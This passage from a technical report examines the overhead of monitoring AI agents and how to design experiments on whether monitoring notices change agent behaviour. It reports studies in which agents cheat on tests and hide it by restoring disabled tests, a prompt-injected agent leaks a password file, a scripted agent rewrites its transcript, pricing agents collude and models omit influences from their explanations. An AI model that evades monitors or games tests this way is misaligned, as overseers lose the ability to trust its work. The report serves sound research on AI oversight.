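Servers for language models process many requests together, so these percentages won't apply to them exactly. But delays on any machine grow steeply as it nears capacity, and this won't show up in a test on a lightly loaded machine. Wei and colleagues ran one request at a time, so their 12% doesn't include time spent waiting behind other requests. The company should repeat its test at several loads, including the load in its busiest hour.

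Contention can also hide the delay in a comparison on live traffic. Suppose the company monitors a random half of its sessions, and both halves run on the same machines. The judge's work slows both halves equally, so the comparison shows no difference even if everyone is waiting 30% longer. To detect the delay, the company has to either give the two halves separate machines or switch monitoring on and off for all sessions, hour by hour in a random order, leaving a gap after each switch for the queues to settle.

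An operator can often avoid the delay by paying for more computing capacity. In the example, a machine 10% faster would bring the load back to 70%. After-the-fact checks can also run overnight, when the agents leave capacity unused, although the company would then learn of a bad payment hours later. An overhead figure is therefore hard to interpret without the load and the number of machines, because the same monitoring can show up as a long delay at one company and a larger bill at another.

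### The cost of recording

Most operators record sessions from inside the application, where the agent's own software writes the spans. In 2010, Google's engineers described Dapper, a tracing system that followed requests through the company's many services. Dapper kept its overhead low by recording only a small share of requests, an early large-scale use of head-based sampling.

Application tracing captures only what the software reports, and for agents this limit matters more than the overhead of tracing. If a coding agent runs a script that starts other programs, the trace may contain only the first command.

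#### Tracing from the operating system

A monitor can instead record from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file a program opens and every connection it makes. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. It tracks every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and discards events from all other programs. It also copies the agent's messages to and from the language model where the encryption software handles them as plain text.

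AgentSight then links the two streams. If the model's reply names a file and a program opens that file within a fraction of a second, AgentSight treats the reply as the cause of the file being opened. In one test, a web page tricked a coding agent into sending a password file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed these to a second language model, which detected the attack. Application tracing could have missed the theft if it happened inside a build script.

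The researchers timed a coding agent, Claude Code, on three tasks:

| Task | Without tracing | With tracing | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead was 2.9%, based on only three runs of each task with tracing and three without. The agent was live, so it could take different steps each time. If run times varied by 5%, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of about 4%, which is larger than two of the three overheads in the table. Comparing untraced runs of the same task with each other would have shown how much of the difference was due to chance. The true overhead may well be small, because kernel tracing does little work for each event, but this test cannot distinguish 1% from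 5%. The timings also leave out the price of the second language model's calls.

Kernel tracing suits the company's file edits better than its payments, because the kernel on the agent's machine handles a file edit directly but handles only the connection to the payment service for a refund.

#### Capturing a model's internal values

Activation probes read a model's internal values, a large amount of data held in the GPU's memory. A probe running on the GPU can read the values there and send out only a score. An operator that wants to store them, perhaps to train new probes later, has to copy them to the computer's main memory, and the usual tools make the model wait for each copy.

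*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a system that avoids most of this waiting. It first quickly copies the values to a reserved area of GPU memory. A separate process then moves them to main memory while the model continues with the next token.

The researchers first ran batches of recorded chat requests on three models. DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time when it captured values at seven points in each layer. The standard method in PyTorch, the software in which many models are written, added 34% to 60% when capturing the same values. The copying method can therefore affect running time far more than the decision to record the values.

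Yu and colleagues also sent requests at random times, at rates from one to 256 a second, which is closer to live traffic. DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6% at moderate rates. Another tool, vLLM Hook, waited for every copy to finish. Even at one request a second, it raised the median wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. These tests include contention between requests, so they are more useful to an operator than timings of single requests. But Yu and colleagues reported medians, so the slowest requests could have been delayed much more.

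DMI-Lib slows down sharply when the model produces values faster than the connection to main memory can carry them. With 325 capture points and a workload of only reading prompts, the running time rose by between 575% and 726%. A larger reserved area only postponed the slowdown. In another overloaded test, skipping some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%.

Skipping requests is a form of sampling, and it can bias later estimates. One of DMI-Lib's built-in rules skips the newest requests in a batch when the reserved area fills up. The recorded requests then underrepresent busy periods, and the sampling probabilities needed to correct for this are unknown. An operator estimating defect rates from the stored values should choose requests at random before the overload starts.

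Recording also takes up memory that could otherwise serve requests. In one set-up, DMI-Lib reduced the number of requests a GPU could handle at once from 124 to 116 and made each step take 3.7% longer. Together these figures imply about 10% less output at full capacity, so an operator who planned only for the 3.7% slowdown would buy too few machines.

Capturing values can slightly change the model's output. Software often speeds up a model by merging several calculations, and a capture point between two of them forces the computer to store and round an intermediate result. Yu and colleagues found that most capture points left the output identical to the last bit, but two kinds changed it when the model used its usual lower-precision arithmetic. A rounding difference can occasionally change which token the model chooses, which could lead an agent to take a different step. The company should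 check that the outputs match before attributing a time difference to recording.

#### Timing the machinery that runs the model

LatencyPrism, from Du and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, times the stages of running a model, such as calls between programs and calculations on the GPU, but does not capture the model's internal values. Its always-on mode collects little more than the size of each batch of requests and how long the batch took. It uses these measurements to predict how long a batch of a given size should take. When batches repeatedly take much longer than predicted, LatencyPrism can turn on detailed tracing to help find the cause.

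The researchers report that the always-on mode reduces throughput by less than 0.5% and adds less than 0.1% to latency, while detailed tracing has an overhead of about 7%. They explain little about how they measured these figures. Their system had run on thousands of processors for more than six months, so the always-on mode's overhead is evidently low enough for practical use. Detailed tracing adds little overhead on average if it runs rarely, but it runs when the system is already slow, so most of its overhead falls on the customers who wait longest.

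An operator could use the same idea to estimate the overhead of monitoring on live traffic by learning the expected times with monitoring off, then turning it on and measuring how far the actual times exceed the predictions. This separates the effect of monitoring from that of heavier requests. The predictions were off by about 6% on average in Du and colleagues' tests, so detecting a 3% overhead would require averaging over many batches. If monitoring were already on while the system learned the expected times, the predictions would include its delay and the estimated overhead would be close to zero.

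The recording overheads come from very different tests, so the table lists the conditions next to each figure.

| System | What it records | Reported overhead | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model traffic and operating-system events | 0.4% to 4.9% longer tasks | Three live coding tasks, three runs each way |
| DMI-Lib, batches | Internal values, seven points per layer | 0.4% to 6.8% longer runs | Recorded chats on three models |
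| DMI-Lib, random arrivals | One set of internal values per layer | About 6% at moderate load | Medians over 30-second runs |
| LatencyPrism, always on | Batch sizes and timings | Under 0.5% of throughput | Little detail given |
| LatencyPrism, detailed tracing | Program calls and GPU operations | About 7% | Little detail given |

### The cost of checking

An inline check usually adds more delay and computation than recording, because a model has to read text and reach a verdict. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead for a small language model that judges each tool call before it runs. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as managing email and bank accounts, in which some of the material the agent reads contains hidden malicious instructions.

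StepGuard took 600 milliseconds to check each tool call. The average task had 4.22 calls, so checking took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the monitored task's total time. That puts the total at about 35 seconds, including 32.4 seconds for everything except checking. If the task would have taken 32.4 seconds without monitoring, checking made it 7.8% longer.

That assumption may not hold, because a check can also change how many steps the agent takes. When StepGuard blocks a call, it asks the agent to reconsider, and the agent may try something else. The researchers' figures for a rival guard, ShieldAgent-THU, suggest that this change in steps matters. ShieldAgent-THU took 896 milliseconds per call and checked 5.86 calls per task, so its checks took 5.25 seconds per task. That was 12.04% of the total time, which leaves about 38 seconds for the rest of the task.

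Tasks took nearly nine seconds longer with ShieldAgent-THU than with StepGuard, and less than three of those seconds were checking time. The agent spent the other six on its own work, perhaps because ShieldAgent-THU blocked more legitimate calls and the agent had to find another way. A false alarm can easily add more delay than a check. In the StepGuard test, the agent took about 7.7 seconds for each tool call. If a guard wrongly blocked 3% of calls and each block led to one more attempt, the average delay per call would rise by 0.23 seconds, more than a third of the time StepGuard takes to check a call.

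Generating text probably takes most of a guard's time. StepGuard is instructed to write an analysis of four to seven sentences before its verdict, and it wrote 196 tokens per call, while ShieldAgent-THU wrote 250. Asking for the verdict alone would be much faster but may make it less accurate. ShieldAgent-THU and a third guard, TS-Guard, were both about 50% slower per call than StepGuard, yet they stopped fewer attacks. Attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases with StepGuard, 6.2% with TS-Guard, and 18.1% with ShieldAgent-THU.

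ADTGuard uses a small add-on that reads internal values from four of the model's layers at each token, so no second language model has to read the text. To compare it with the guards for tool calls, we apply the measured delays to the same hypothetical session, in which the agent makes five tool calls and writes 1,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows the results.

| Check | What it examines | Delay per check | Test | Delay in the same session |
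|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | Every tool call | 600 ms | AgentDojo tasks | 3.0 s |
| ShieldAgent-THU | Every tool call | 896 ms | AgentDojo tasks | 4.5 s |
| TS-Guard | Every tool call | 916 ms | AgentDojo tasks | 4.6 s |
| ADTGuard | Every token | 2.33 ms | Single requests on one GPU | 2.3 s |

The comparison between ADTGuard and the others is rough, because the researchers used different models and tasks. It also depends on how much the agent writes. One StepGuard check takes as long as about 257 ADTGuard checks, so an agent that writes more than about 257 tokens per tool call would wait longer for ADTGuard. Reasoning models often write far more than that. The two monitors also detect different problems. Wei and colleagues trained ADTGuard to recognise harmful text, so it would not be expected to flag a polite message that refunds the kettle to the wrong account.

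Choosing which actions to check saves more time than choosing a faster guard. If the company used StepGuard on five tool calls in every session, its customers would wait a total of 83 hours a day. If it checked only the refund call in each of the 1,000 payment sessions, the total would be ten minutes. Lookups seldom need an inline check, since the company can usually correct them afterwards.

The company can hide some of the remaining delay by letting the agent carry on while the guard works. For example, the agent could start looking up an order before the guard has approved the lookup, and use the result only after approval. This works only for actions that change nothing and whose requests reveal nothing to an outsider, so a payment has to wait for approval. Wei and colleagues ran the model and ADTGuard in turn, so running them partly at the same time might reduce the 12%.

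### Computing cost without delay

Running a check alongside the model can remove the delay, but the check still adds computing cost, so a figure for one is a poor guide to the other. For example, the 7.24% for StepGuard is a share of time. StepGuard rereads the session's history at each call, and its share of the computing cost could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, increased computation by about 23%. Their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, increases it by about 1%, partly because it runs its most computationally demanding check only on suspicious traffic. According to Wei and colleagues, the new version also reads the model's internal activations. Like an activation probe, such a check needs little extra computation.

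Under the formula for staged checking, few exchanges can reach the second stage if the total overhead is to stay below 1%. If the second-stage check still adds 23% when it reads everything, it must read less than 4.3% of traffic, even if the light check adds nothing. If the light check adds 0.5%, the limit falls to 2.2%.

The computing overhead of such a system therefore depends on what people send it. If an attack or a badly chosen threshold raised the flagged share from 2% to 10%, the overhead in this example would grow from about 1% to 2.8%. An operator that had measured overhead only on ordinary traffic would not have set aside the capacity, so the extra checks would compete with the agents for the same machines. The company should include a burst of suspicious requests in its replay and measure how long ordinary customers wait while the compute-intensive check processes them.

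## Testing whether monitoring changes how an agent behaves

To test whether monitoring changes how its agents behave, a company can record every session in the same way, by a means the agents cannot perceive, and vary only what they can perceive, such as a sentence about monitoring in their instructions. A judge then examines all the sessions without knowing which instructions each agent had. The company has to record even the sessions meant to show unmonitored behaviour, because otherwise it would not know what the agents did. Recording is itself monitoring, but an agent can change its behaviour in response only if something reveals the monitoring to it.

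This kind of test measures how agents respond to signs of monitoring. Monitoring also causes delays on busy machines, but measuring those requires the timing tests described earlier.

### Recording without the agent noticing

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran each coding agent inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer with no network access. Software outside the container kept a signed record of every tool call, and the operating system counted any attempts to use the network. After the agent finished, Ghosh copied its files and ran hidden tests on the copy. In most comparisons, the conditions differed by a single sentence in the agent's instructions.

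Some misconduct would have gone undetected if only the finished work had been kept. In three sessions, the agent disabled a test it could not pass, ran the tests and then restored the original test, leaving no trace in the final files.

The agent must also be unable to alter the record. In one demonstration, a scripted program standing in for the agent sent a secret credential to an outside address and then rewrote its own transcript. A simple keyword monitor that relied on the transcript missed the theft, but the signed record still included the theft.

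The example company could record its agents' calls at the gateway that passes them to the order database and the payment service. It should check that the recorder leaves no log files in the agents' working folders and adds the same delay to every session. Some models may treat every session as recorded, whatever their instructions. They would then behave alike in every arm, so a finding of no difference would not show how they would act if they did not expect monitoring.

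### The four arms

Suppose the company randomly assigns its file-edit sessions to four arms. In three of the arms, it adds a 13-word sentence to the agent's instructions.

| Arm | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| No notice | None |
| Monitoring notice | A reviewer will read the full record of this session after it ends. |
| Neutral sentence | The shop opened in 1998 and sells kitchen goods from three separate warehouses. |
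| Nobody watching | No one will ever read a record of this session after it ends. |

Comparing the monitoring notice with the neutral sentence isolates the effect of the notice's meaning, since both arms have an extra sentence of the same length. Comparing the neutral sentence with no notice measures the effect of an extra sentence. The difference between the monitoring notice and no notice combines both effects and is the change the company would see if it added the notice to every session.

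Comparing "nobody watching" with the neutral sentence shows whether a promise of privacy changes behaviour. Such a promise is a poor substitute for an arm without a notice, because it also mentions monitoring. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) gave agents one of five descriptions of who was observing them, and all five mentioned observation. If agents told they were observed behave differently from agents told they were not, a study with this design cannot show which description caused the difference.

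The monitoring notice should not mention the rule the company wants its agents to follow. One of Ghosh's notices told the agent that an AI reviewer would check the session for cheating or tampering with tests. This notice announces monitoring and reminds the agent that cheating is wrong, so either could explain a drop in cheating. Ghosh tested a plain statement of the rule separately, but concluded that the data could not separate the two explanations. If the company wants to include a rule, it should put the same rule in all four arms.

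The company also has to make sure the sentence reaches the agent in time. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested how a teammate's chat message influenced coding agents. In the pilot, 36 agents submitted their work without reading the message. The researchers changed the timing of the alert and recorded which agents opened the chat, but one of the seven models still never opened it. Putting the sentence in the opening instructions avoids this problem, provided the software keeps it there when the agent summarises its earlier work in a long session.

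All the arms should run at the same time, since a provider may update a model from one week to the next. After testing several notices, Ghosh repeated 20 of the original tasks without a notice. The agent cheated on ten of them, compared with six the first time. The difference could be due to chance, or something could have changed. In a later study, Ghosh ran the arms side by side.

### What a false statement costs

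The company will judge the sessions in every arm, so the monitoring notice is true and the promise of privacy is false. Ghosh similarly told an agent that one of its tools was "not recorded or reviewed" while recording that tool like any other. In one session, the agent repeated the claim in its final report, so the claim had evidently reached the model, but this does not show that the model treated it as true.

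Falsehoods like this can make later notices less effective. Developers train new models on published text, which may include papers and transcripts that reveal the trick. An agent that keeps memories between sessions may also store evidence that contradicts the promise. Once a model discounts such statements, the "nobody watching" arm no longer tests how it behaves when it believes it is unmonitored. The model may also discount true monitoring notices, and the company would lose a cheap way of discouraging misconduct. If a notice had no effect in a later experiment, the company would also find it harder to tell whether monitoring makes no difference or the model disbelieved the notice.

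If all the checks happen after the session ends, the company could truthfully say "No one is watching this session while it runs" instead. This is a weaker promise, so it may have a smaller effect. For live traffic, the company would probably do better to drop the false statement and run the other three arms, which are enough to measure the effect of the notice.

### A placebo-controlled experiment on budgets

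The neutral sentence works like a placebo in a drug trial. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used such a sentence to test whether coding agents do better when they know how many tokens they may use.

The agents had to repair 136 faulty Python functions. After each attempt, an agent learned only how many hidden tests its program had passed. The researchers ran every task four times in each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. In three conditions, they enforced a limit of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two typical attempts. The other two had only a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

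| Token limit enforced | Sentence added | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | Budget | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% |

The experiment would have suggested that agents benefit from knowing their budget if it had not included a neutral sentence for comparison. Under the enforced limit, the budget sentence raised the share of tasks solved by 4.4 percentage points compared with no added sentence (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). The neutral sentence, which described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations, raised it by 7.2 points (4.0 to 10.5). The share was 2.8 points lower with the budget sentence than with the neutral one (interval for the change −6.2 to 0.7).

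Nabi and colleagues conclude that adding a sentence of any content shifted outcomes. Their evidence for "any content" is fairly weak. They tried only one neutral sentence at the start of the task, and its mention of evaluations may have affected the agents. When they repeated the comparison with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the budget sentence did not help. Agents solved 57.4% of tasks both with it and with no added sentence, compared with 61.5% with the neutral sentence. Oddly, agents with no added sentence did better with 1,000 tokens than with 1,532 (53.5%). The 53.5% may have been low by chance, which would make the neutral sentence look more helpful than it was.

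This experiment concerned budgets, so it provides no evidence about how agents respond to monitoring. But it does show that monitoring studies need a neutral arm, in which the text added to the agent's instructions doesn't mention monitoring. Ghosh, Ozer and colleagues, and Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, all added monitoring notices to agents' instructions, but none included a neutral arm. An effect of a few percentage points in such a study could come from the extra text alone.

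A neutral sentence does not always have much effect. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing connections that do not exist. An unrelated reminder of about the same length produced smaller or inconsistent changes in the models' internal activity. A monitoring study would do well to use several neutral sentences, as Nabi and colleagues suggest for budgets. If they all give similar results, the company can be more confident that their wording does not matter. None of them should mention tests or evaluations, because that might lead the agent to expect monitoring.

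If the company repeats its monitoring notice at every step, it should repeat the neutral sentence too. Nabi and colleagues did this when they gave agents a running count of remaining tokens. Agents that saw the count solved 58.0% of tasks, and agents that saw a neutral log message at each turn solved 58.7%.

### How many sessions the test needs

Suppose the company wants to be able to tell a defect rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With defect rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of judged sessions needed in each arm is approximately

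*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The terms in square brackets add up to 0.0247, and the squared difference is 0.000025. The company therefore needs about 7,750 sessions per arm, or 31,000 across all four arms. Judging them at $0.05 per file edit costs $1,550, nearly eight days of the entire inspection budget.

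The table shows what it would take to detect a rise of one half in each class's defect rate.

| Class | Rates compared | Sessions per arm | Cost of four arms | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lookups | 0.1% and 0.15% | 78,400 | $6,270 | 31 |
| B: file edits | 1% and 1.5% | 7,750 | $1,550 | 8 |
| C: payments | 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 | $590 | 6 |

Testing payments uses the least budget of any class because payment defects are common. Three days of budget would cover the test, but the company needs six days to collect enough sessions. In any class, halving the difference that the test must detect roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed.

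These figures assume a perfect judge and a single planned comparison. To test three comparisons and keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%, the company can use a significance level of 1.67% for each, which requires about 10,300 file edits per arm. Alternatively, it can choose one main comparison beforehand, as Nabi and colleagues did, and treat the others as exploratory.

Errors by the judge matter more. The judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, would flag 3.8% of sessions in one arm and 4.2% in the other, and most of those flags would be false alarms. Detecting that difference would take about 40,300 sessions per arm and cost about $8,060 for all four arms.

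#### Users and shared memory

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. If the company assigns whole users to arms, with ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same user, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the number of file edits needed per arm from 7,750 to about 14,700.

Assigning each session separately avoids most of this increase, because a user's habits then affect all the arms about equally. But it fails if the agent remembers earlier sessions. An agent that received the monitoring notice on Monday might store it in memory and retrieve it on Tuesday, in a session that was supposed to have no notice. The company should therefore assign all sessions that share a memory to the same arm.

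This can make the test impossible if many users share a memory. Suppose the company gives each arm ten separate copies of the agent's memory, and sessions that use the same copy have a correlation of only 0.01. No matter how many sessions the company judges, each arm can't provide more information than 10/0.01, or 1,000, independent sessions would. To reach the equivalent of 7,750, the company would need at least 78 copies per arm, and more unless each copy served a very large number of sessions. Switching off shared memory during the test would be easier, but the results might not apply to agents that have it.

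Ozer and colleagues faced a similar problem because the three agents in each of their teams shared a chat. They calculated their margins of error by repeatedly redrawing whole teams at random, so that teammates stayed together.

#### Tasks that tempt the agent

Researchers need far fewer sessions if they give agents tasks on which misconduct is common. Ghosh, and separately Ozer and Nti, used programming tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In Ghosh's study, one model cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks when it was not shown a notice. At that rate, researchers need only about 90 sessions per arm to detect a fall by half, and fewer if they use the same tasks in every arm.

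A pilot should come first to measure the baseline rate of misbehavior, because a notice of monitoring cannot lower a rate of zero. Of the seven models that Ozer and colleagues tested, two never cheated and one always did, so the rates for these three could have changed in only one direction.

The result may not hold for ordinary traffic. A monitoring notice could discourage an agent from taking a shortcut without making it any better at copying an account number. If most of the shop's defects are honest mistakes, the notice could have a large effect on tempting tasks but a very small one on customers' tasks.

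### Faults that can look like an effect or hide one

A judge that knows about the notice may hold monitored sessions to a different standard. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small language models choose the better of two summaries, each labeled with the kind of system that had supposedly written it. In most tests, the two summaries had the same content, so the labels were the only important difference. The judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts when true labels replaced false ones, but only 5% to 22% when they had to write down their evidence before scoring. Larger judges may be less easily swayed, and judging a session is a different task from comparing summaries.

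A judge's explanation may not reveal that the notice influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that language models often changed their verdicts in response to superficial information without mentioning it. The company can test for this by copying some sessions, swapping the notices between the arms, and checking whether the verdicts change.

The remedy is to remove the notice from the trace before the judge reads it, along with any remark by the agent that reveals it. Ozer and colleagues hid the monitoring sentence, the experimental condition and the model's name from their judges. A person who did not know the conditions then checked a 20% sample. For their main outcome, Ozer and Nti tested the agents' code instead of using a judge. For some defects, the shop could likewise have a program compare the account that received a refund with the account on the order.

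Monitored sessions may also have fewer defects because an inline check blocks the calls that would cause them. If so, the monitored arm should have shorter sessions and more blocked calls than the other arms, but about as many attempted defects. To avoid this, the company can set the check to record its verdicts in every arm without blocking anything. If that is too dangerous for payments, it can block flagged payments in every arm and count the attempts.

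A difference in session length does not always indicate a fault. An agent that refuses to cheat on an impossible task may keep trying until it runs out of turns. In Ghosh's first study, 21% of sessions without a notice and 30% of sessions with one reached the 30-turn limit, although the two groups had different mixes of models and tasks. Dropping unfinished sessions from the analysis could therefore remove more honest sessions from one arm than from another.

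When the arms share a cache or a queue, one arm can affect another. A cache that stores complete answers may give an agent in the no-notice arm an answer that a monitored agent produced. Long, identical responses in different arms are a sign of this. A shared queue can hide an effect, as it can in timing tests, if extra checks on monitored sessions make sessions in every arm time out. When this happens, the no-notice arm gets worse as the company raises the share of monitored sessions. Separate caches and queues prevent both problems.

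Finally, the outcome may be stylistic. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo had AI agents debate whether artificial intelligence can be conscious, and measured how varied their vocabulary was. Variety increased by 24.9% over the debate when the agents' instructions described university researchers observing them, and by 20.6% when the instructions ruled out observation. With 20 debates in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant. When Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the debates, they found that the agents argued the same positions at the same depth but organised their arguments differently.

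This fault is present when a measure such as vocabulary or message length changes while task success and the number of defects stay the same. A monitored shop agent might write a more formal confirmation and still send the kettle refund to the wrong account. The company should decide before the test which defects to count, so that it is not tempted to report whichever measure happens to change.

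## What experiments have found about agents that are monitored

Researchers have tested several ways monitoring might change an agent. They have told agents that someone was watching, altered models to treat requests as tests, penalised models for reasoning that a monitor flagged, and blocked suspicious actions. None of the experiments described here used customers' sessions. An operator can learn from them what kinds of change to look for, but much less about how large those changes will be.

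### Telling agents that someone is watching

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo gave their debating agents five different notices about observation. They measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and calculated how much this ratio rose from the first round of a debate to the last.

| What the notice told the agents | Rise in variety | Average message |
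|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring the debate | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| The debate is monitored (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring it, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is monitoring it | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are the audience, but nobody is monitoring it | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

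Variety rose in every condition, even when the notice ruled out monitoring. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the top and bottom rows of the table differed significantly. Agents in the bottom row also wrote messages about 3% longer than the others. Longer texts repeat more words, so length may explain a little of the difference.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo suggest that agents respond less to an automated auditor than to human researchers. The gap was 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about five, so chance could easily explain it. A real difference would matter to the example company, whose judge is a language model.

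They also ran four of the conditions twice. In three of them, the two averages matched to a tenth of a percentage point. Individual debates varied so much that two averages of 20 debates would normally differ by a point or two. Independent runs are unlikely to match so closely, so it is hard to treat the second run as confirmation of the first.

#### What models disclose

An agent's vocabulary is weak evidence of whether it behaves well. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, came closer to measuring honesty by checking whether a model's explanation mentioned a hint that could have influenced its answer. Eleven models answered multiple-choice exam questions, each containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B.

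In the monitored condition, the instructions also included a notice that the model's reasoning was being monitored and logged for research. Models mentioned the hint in 21.8% of trials with this notice and 20.7% without it (*p* = 0.38). If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, which rules out a large average effect.

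The notice also asked the model to make sure that its explanation accurately reflected its reasoning. That request should have made an effect easier to find, so the small difference is fairly convincing. But the scoring was crude. A keyword search counted even ordinary phrases like "note that" as mentions of the hint. Such errors could hide a small difference between the two conditions.

The average also hides differences between models. Claude Opus 4 mentioned the hint in 15.0% of trials with the notice and 7.0% without it, and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 in 9.6% and 3.3%. Grok 4 and Kimi K2 mentioned it slightly less often with the notice. Each model had about 200 trials per condition, so the two increases are larger than chance usually produces, but they look more certain than they are because they were picked as the largest changes among 11 models. An operator should test the model it uses instead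 of relying on the average.

Mehta then tried stronger wording on a smaller set of trials, with a notice that warned of consequences for hiding influences and promised higher ratings for transparency. The share of mentions was 39.5% under this notice and 33.2% under the plain one. With about 220 trials for each wording, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so the increase could be due to chance. Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of monitoring, because the stronger notice added a penalty and a reward.

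Instructing the models to look for hints and report them had a much larger effect. With that instruction, every explanation in the main experiment mentioned the hint. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hints, the models still reported a hint 68.2% of the time. In a further test, the instruction lowered the share of correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7%, while the monitoring notice left it almost unchanged at 44.1%. Adding reporting instructions to a monitoring notice could therefore harm agents' work more than the notice alone would.

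The false reports also weaken another of Mehta's conclusions. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, models said yes in 99.4% of the baseline trials, and Mehta infers that they had deliberately left the hint out of their explanations. But models that report hints where there are none may also say yes to a leading question.

The findings from the debates and the exam questions can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. A notice can change a model's writing style without making it disclose more. In the debates, GPT-5.2's vocabulary varied with the notice, but the arguments stayed the same. In Mehta's trials, the same model mentioned the hint 2.0% of the time without the notice and 0.5% with it. If a company's agents write more formally after it announces monitoring, that is no reason to expect them to admit more mistakes.

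#### What agents do

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested how notices affect agents' actions. Two copies of a small reasoning model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise profit. The price would be $1.47 under full competition and $1.93 if the two acted together as a monopoly. The paper reports profits on a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is monopoly.

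| Notice | Average price | Profit on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Behaviour and thoughts will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |

Each row averages 20 runs. Telling the agents that someone would monitor their behaviour lowered profits by 0.16, but the margin of error is about 0.22. The clearest change was in the last row, where the price fell by ten cents, with a margin of error of about eight. That was the strongest of six comparisons (three notices, each judged by price and by profit), so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The paper describes the effect of the notices as marginal.

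The same experiment shows that judging an intervention by one outcome can mislead. When the agents were instructed to avoid collusion, profits fell to 0.19, which looks like an improvement on its own, but the average price rose to $1.90. The agents had set prices so badly that the firms earned less and customers paid more. An operator who counts only defects could make a similar mistake, since an agent that issues fewer refunds of any kind will also issue fewer wrong ones.

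None of these three studies gave agents a neutral sentence for comparison, so some of the changes may come from the extra text, as in the experiment on token budgets.

### Recognising a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may infer both that someone will examine its answer and that its actions have no real consequences. An agent that notices a monitor in deployment has reason to infer only the first, so experiments on test recognition are indirect evidence about the effects of monitoring.

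Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, altered three open models to make them more or less likely to treat a request as a test. They first collected the models' reasoning about harmful requests, some of which named plausible websites and others obviously fictitious ones. A judge marked the passages in which a model mentioned that it might be facing a test. Abdelnabi and Salem then trained a probe to distinguish a model's internal activations in those passages from its activations in ordinary ones. The probe was correct at least 92.7% of the time. They then found the parts of the model that best matched the probe's pattern and adjusted those parts to strengthen or weaken the pattern.

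The adjustment changed the reasoning as intended. One of the models, QwQ, originally mentioned a test in 17.7% of its responses to one set of requests. That share rose to 57.9% when the researchers strengthened the pattern and fell to 0.8% when they weakened it.

They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, and counted how often each model used the document tool to carry them out. The table gives the results for requests that named a real institution.

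| Model | Unaltered | Test recognition strengthened | Test recognition weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more often when they were altered to suspect that they were being tested, perhaps because they then expected that no one would be harmed. The unaltered models also carried out nearly twice as many tasks when the institution was obviously fictitious.

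Qwen3's results are harder to explain. It also complied more often when the institution was fictitious, but its compliance doubled when the researchers weakened its tendency to infer that it was being tested. One possible explanation is that Qwen3 complies more when it infers that the scenario isn't real but less when it infers that it is being examined. If so, detecting a monitor in deployment would make Qwen3 behave better, but this experiment cannot separate the two inferences well enough to confirm that.

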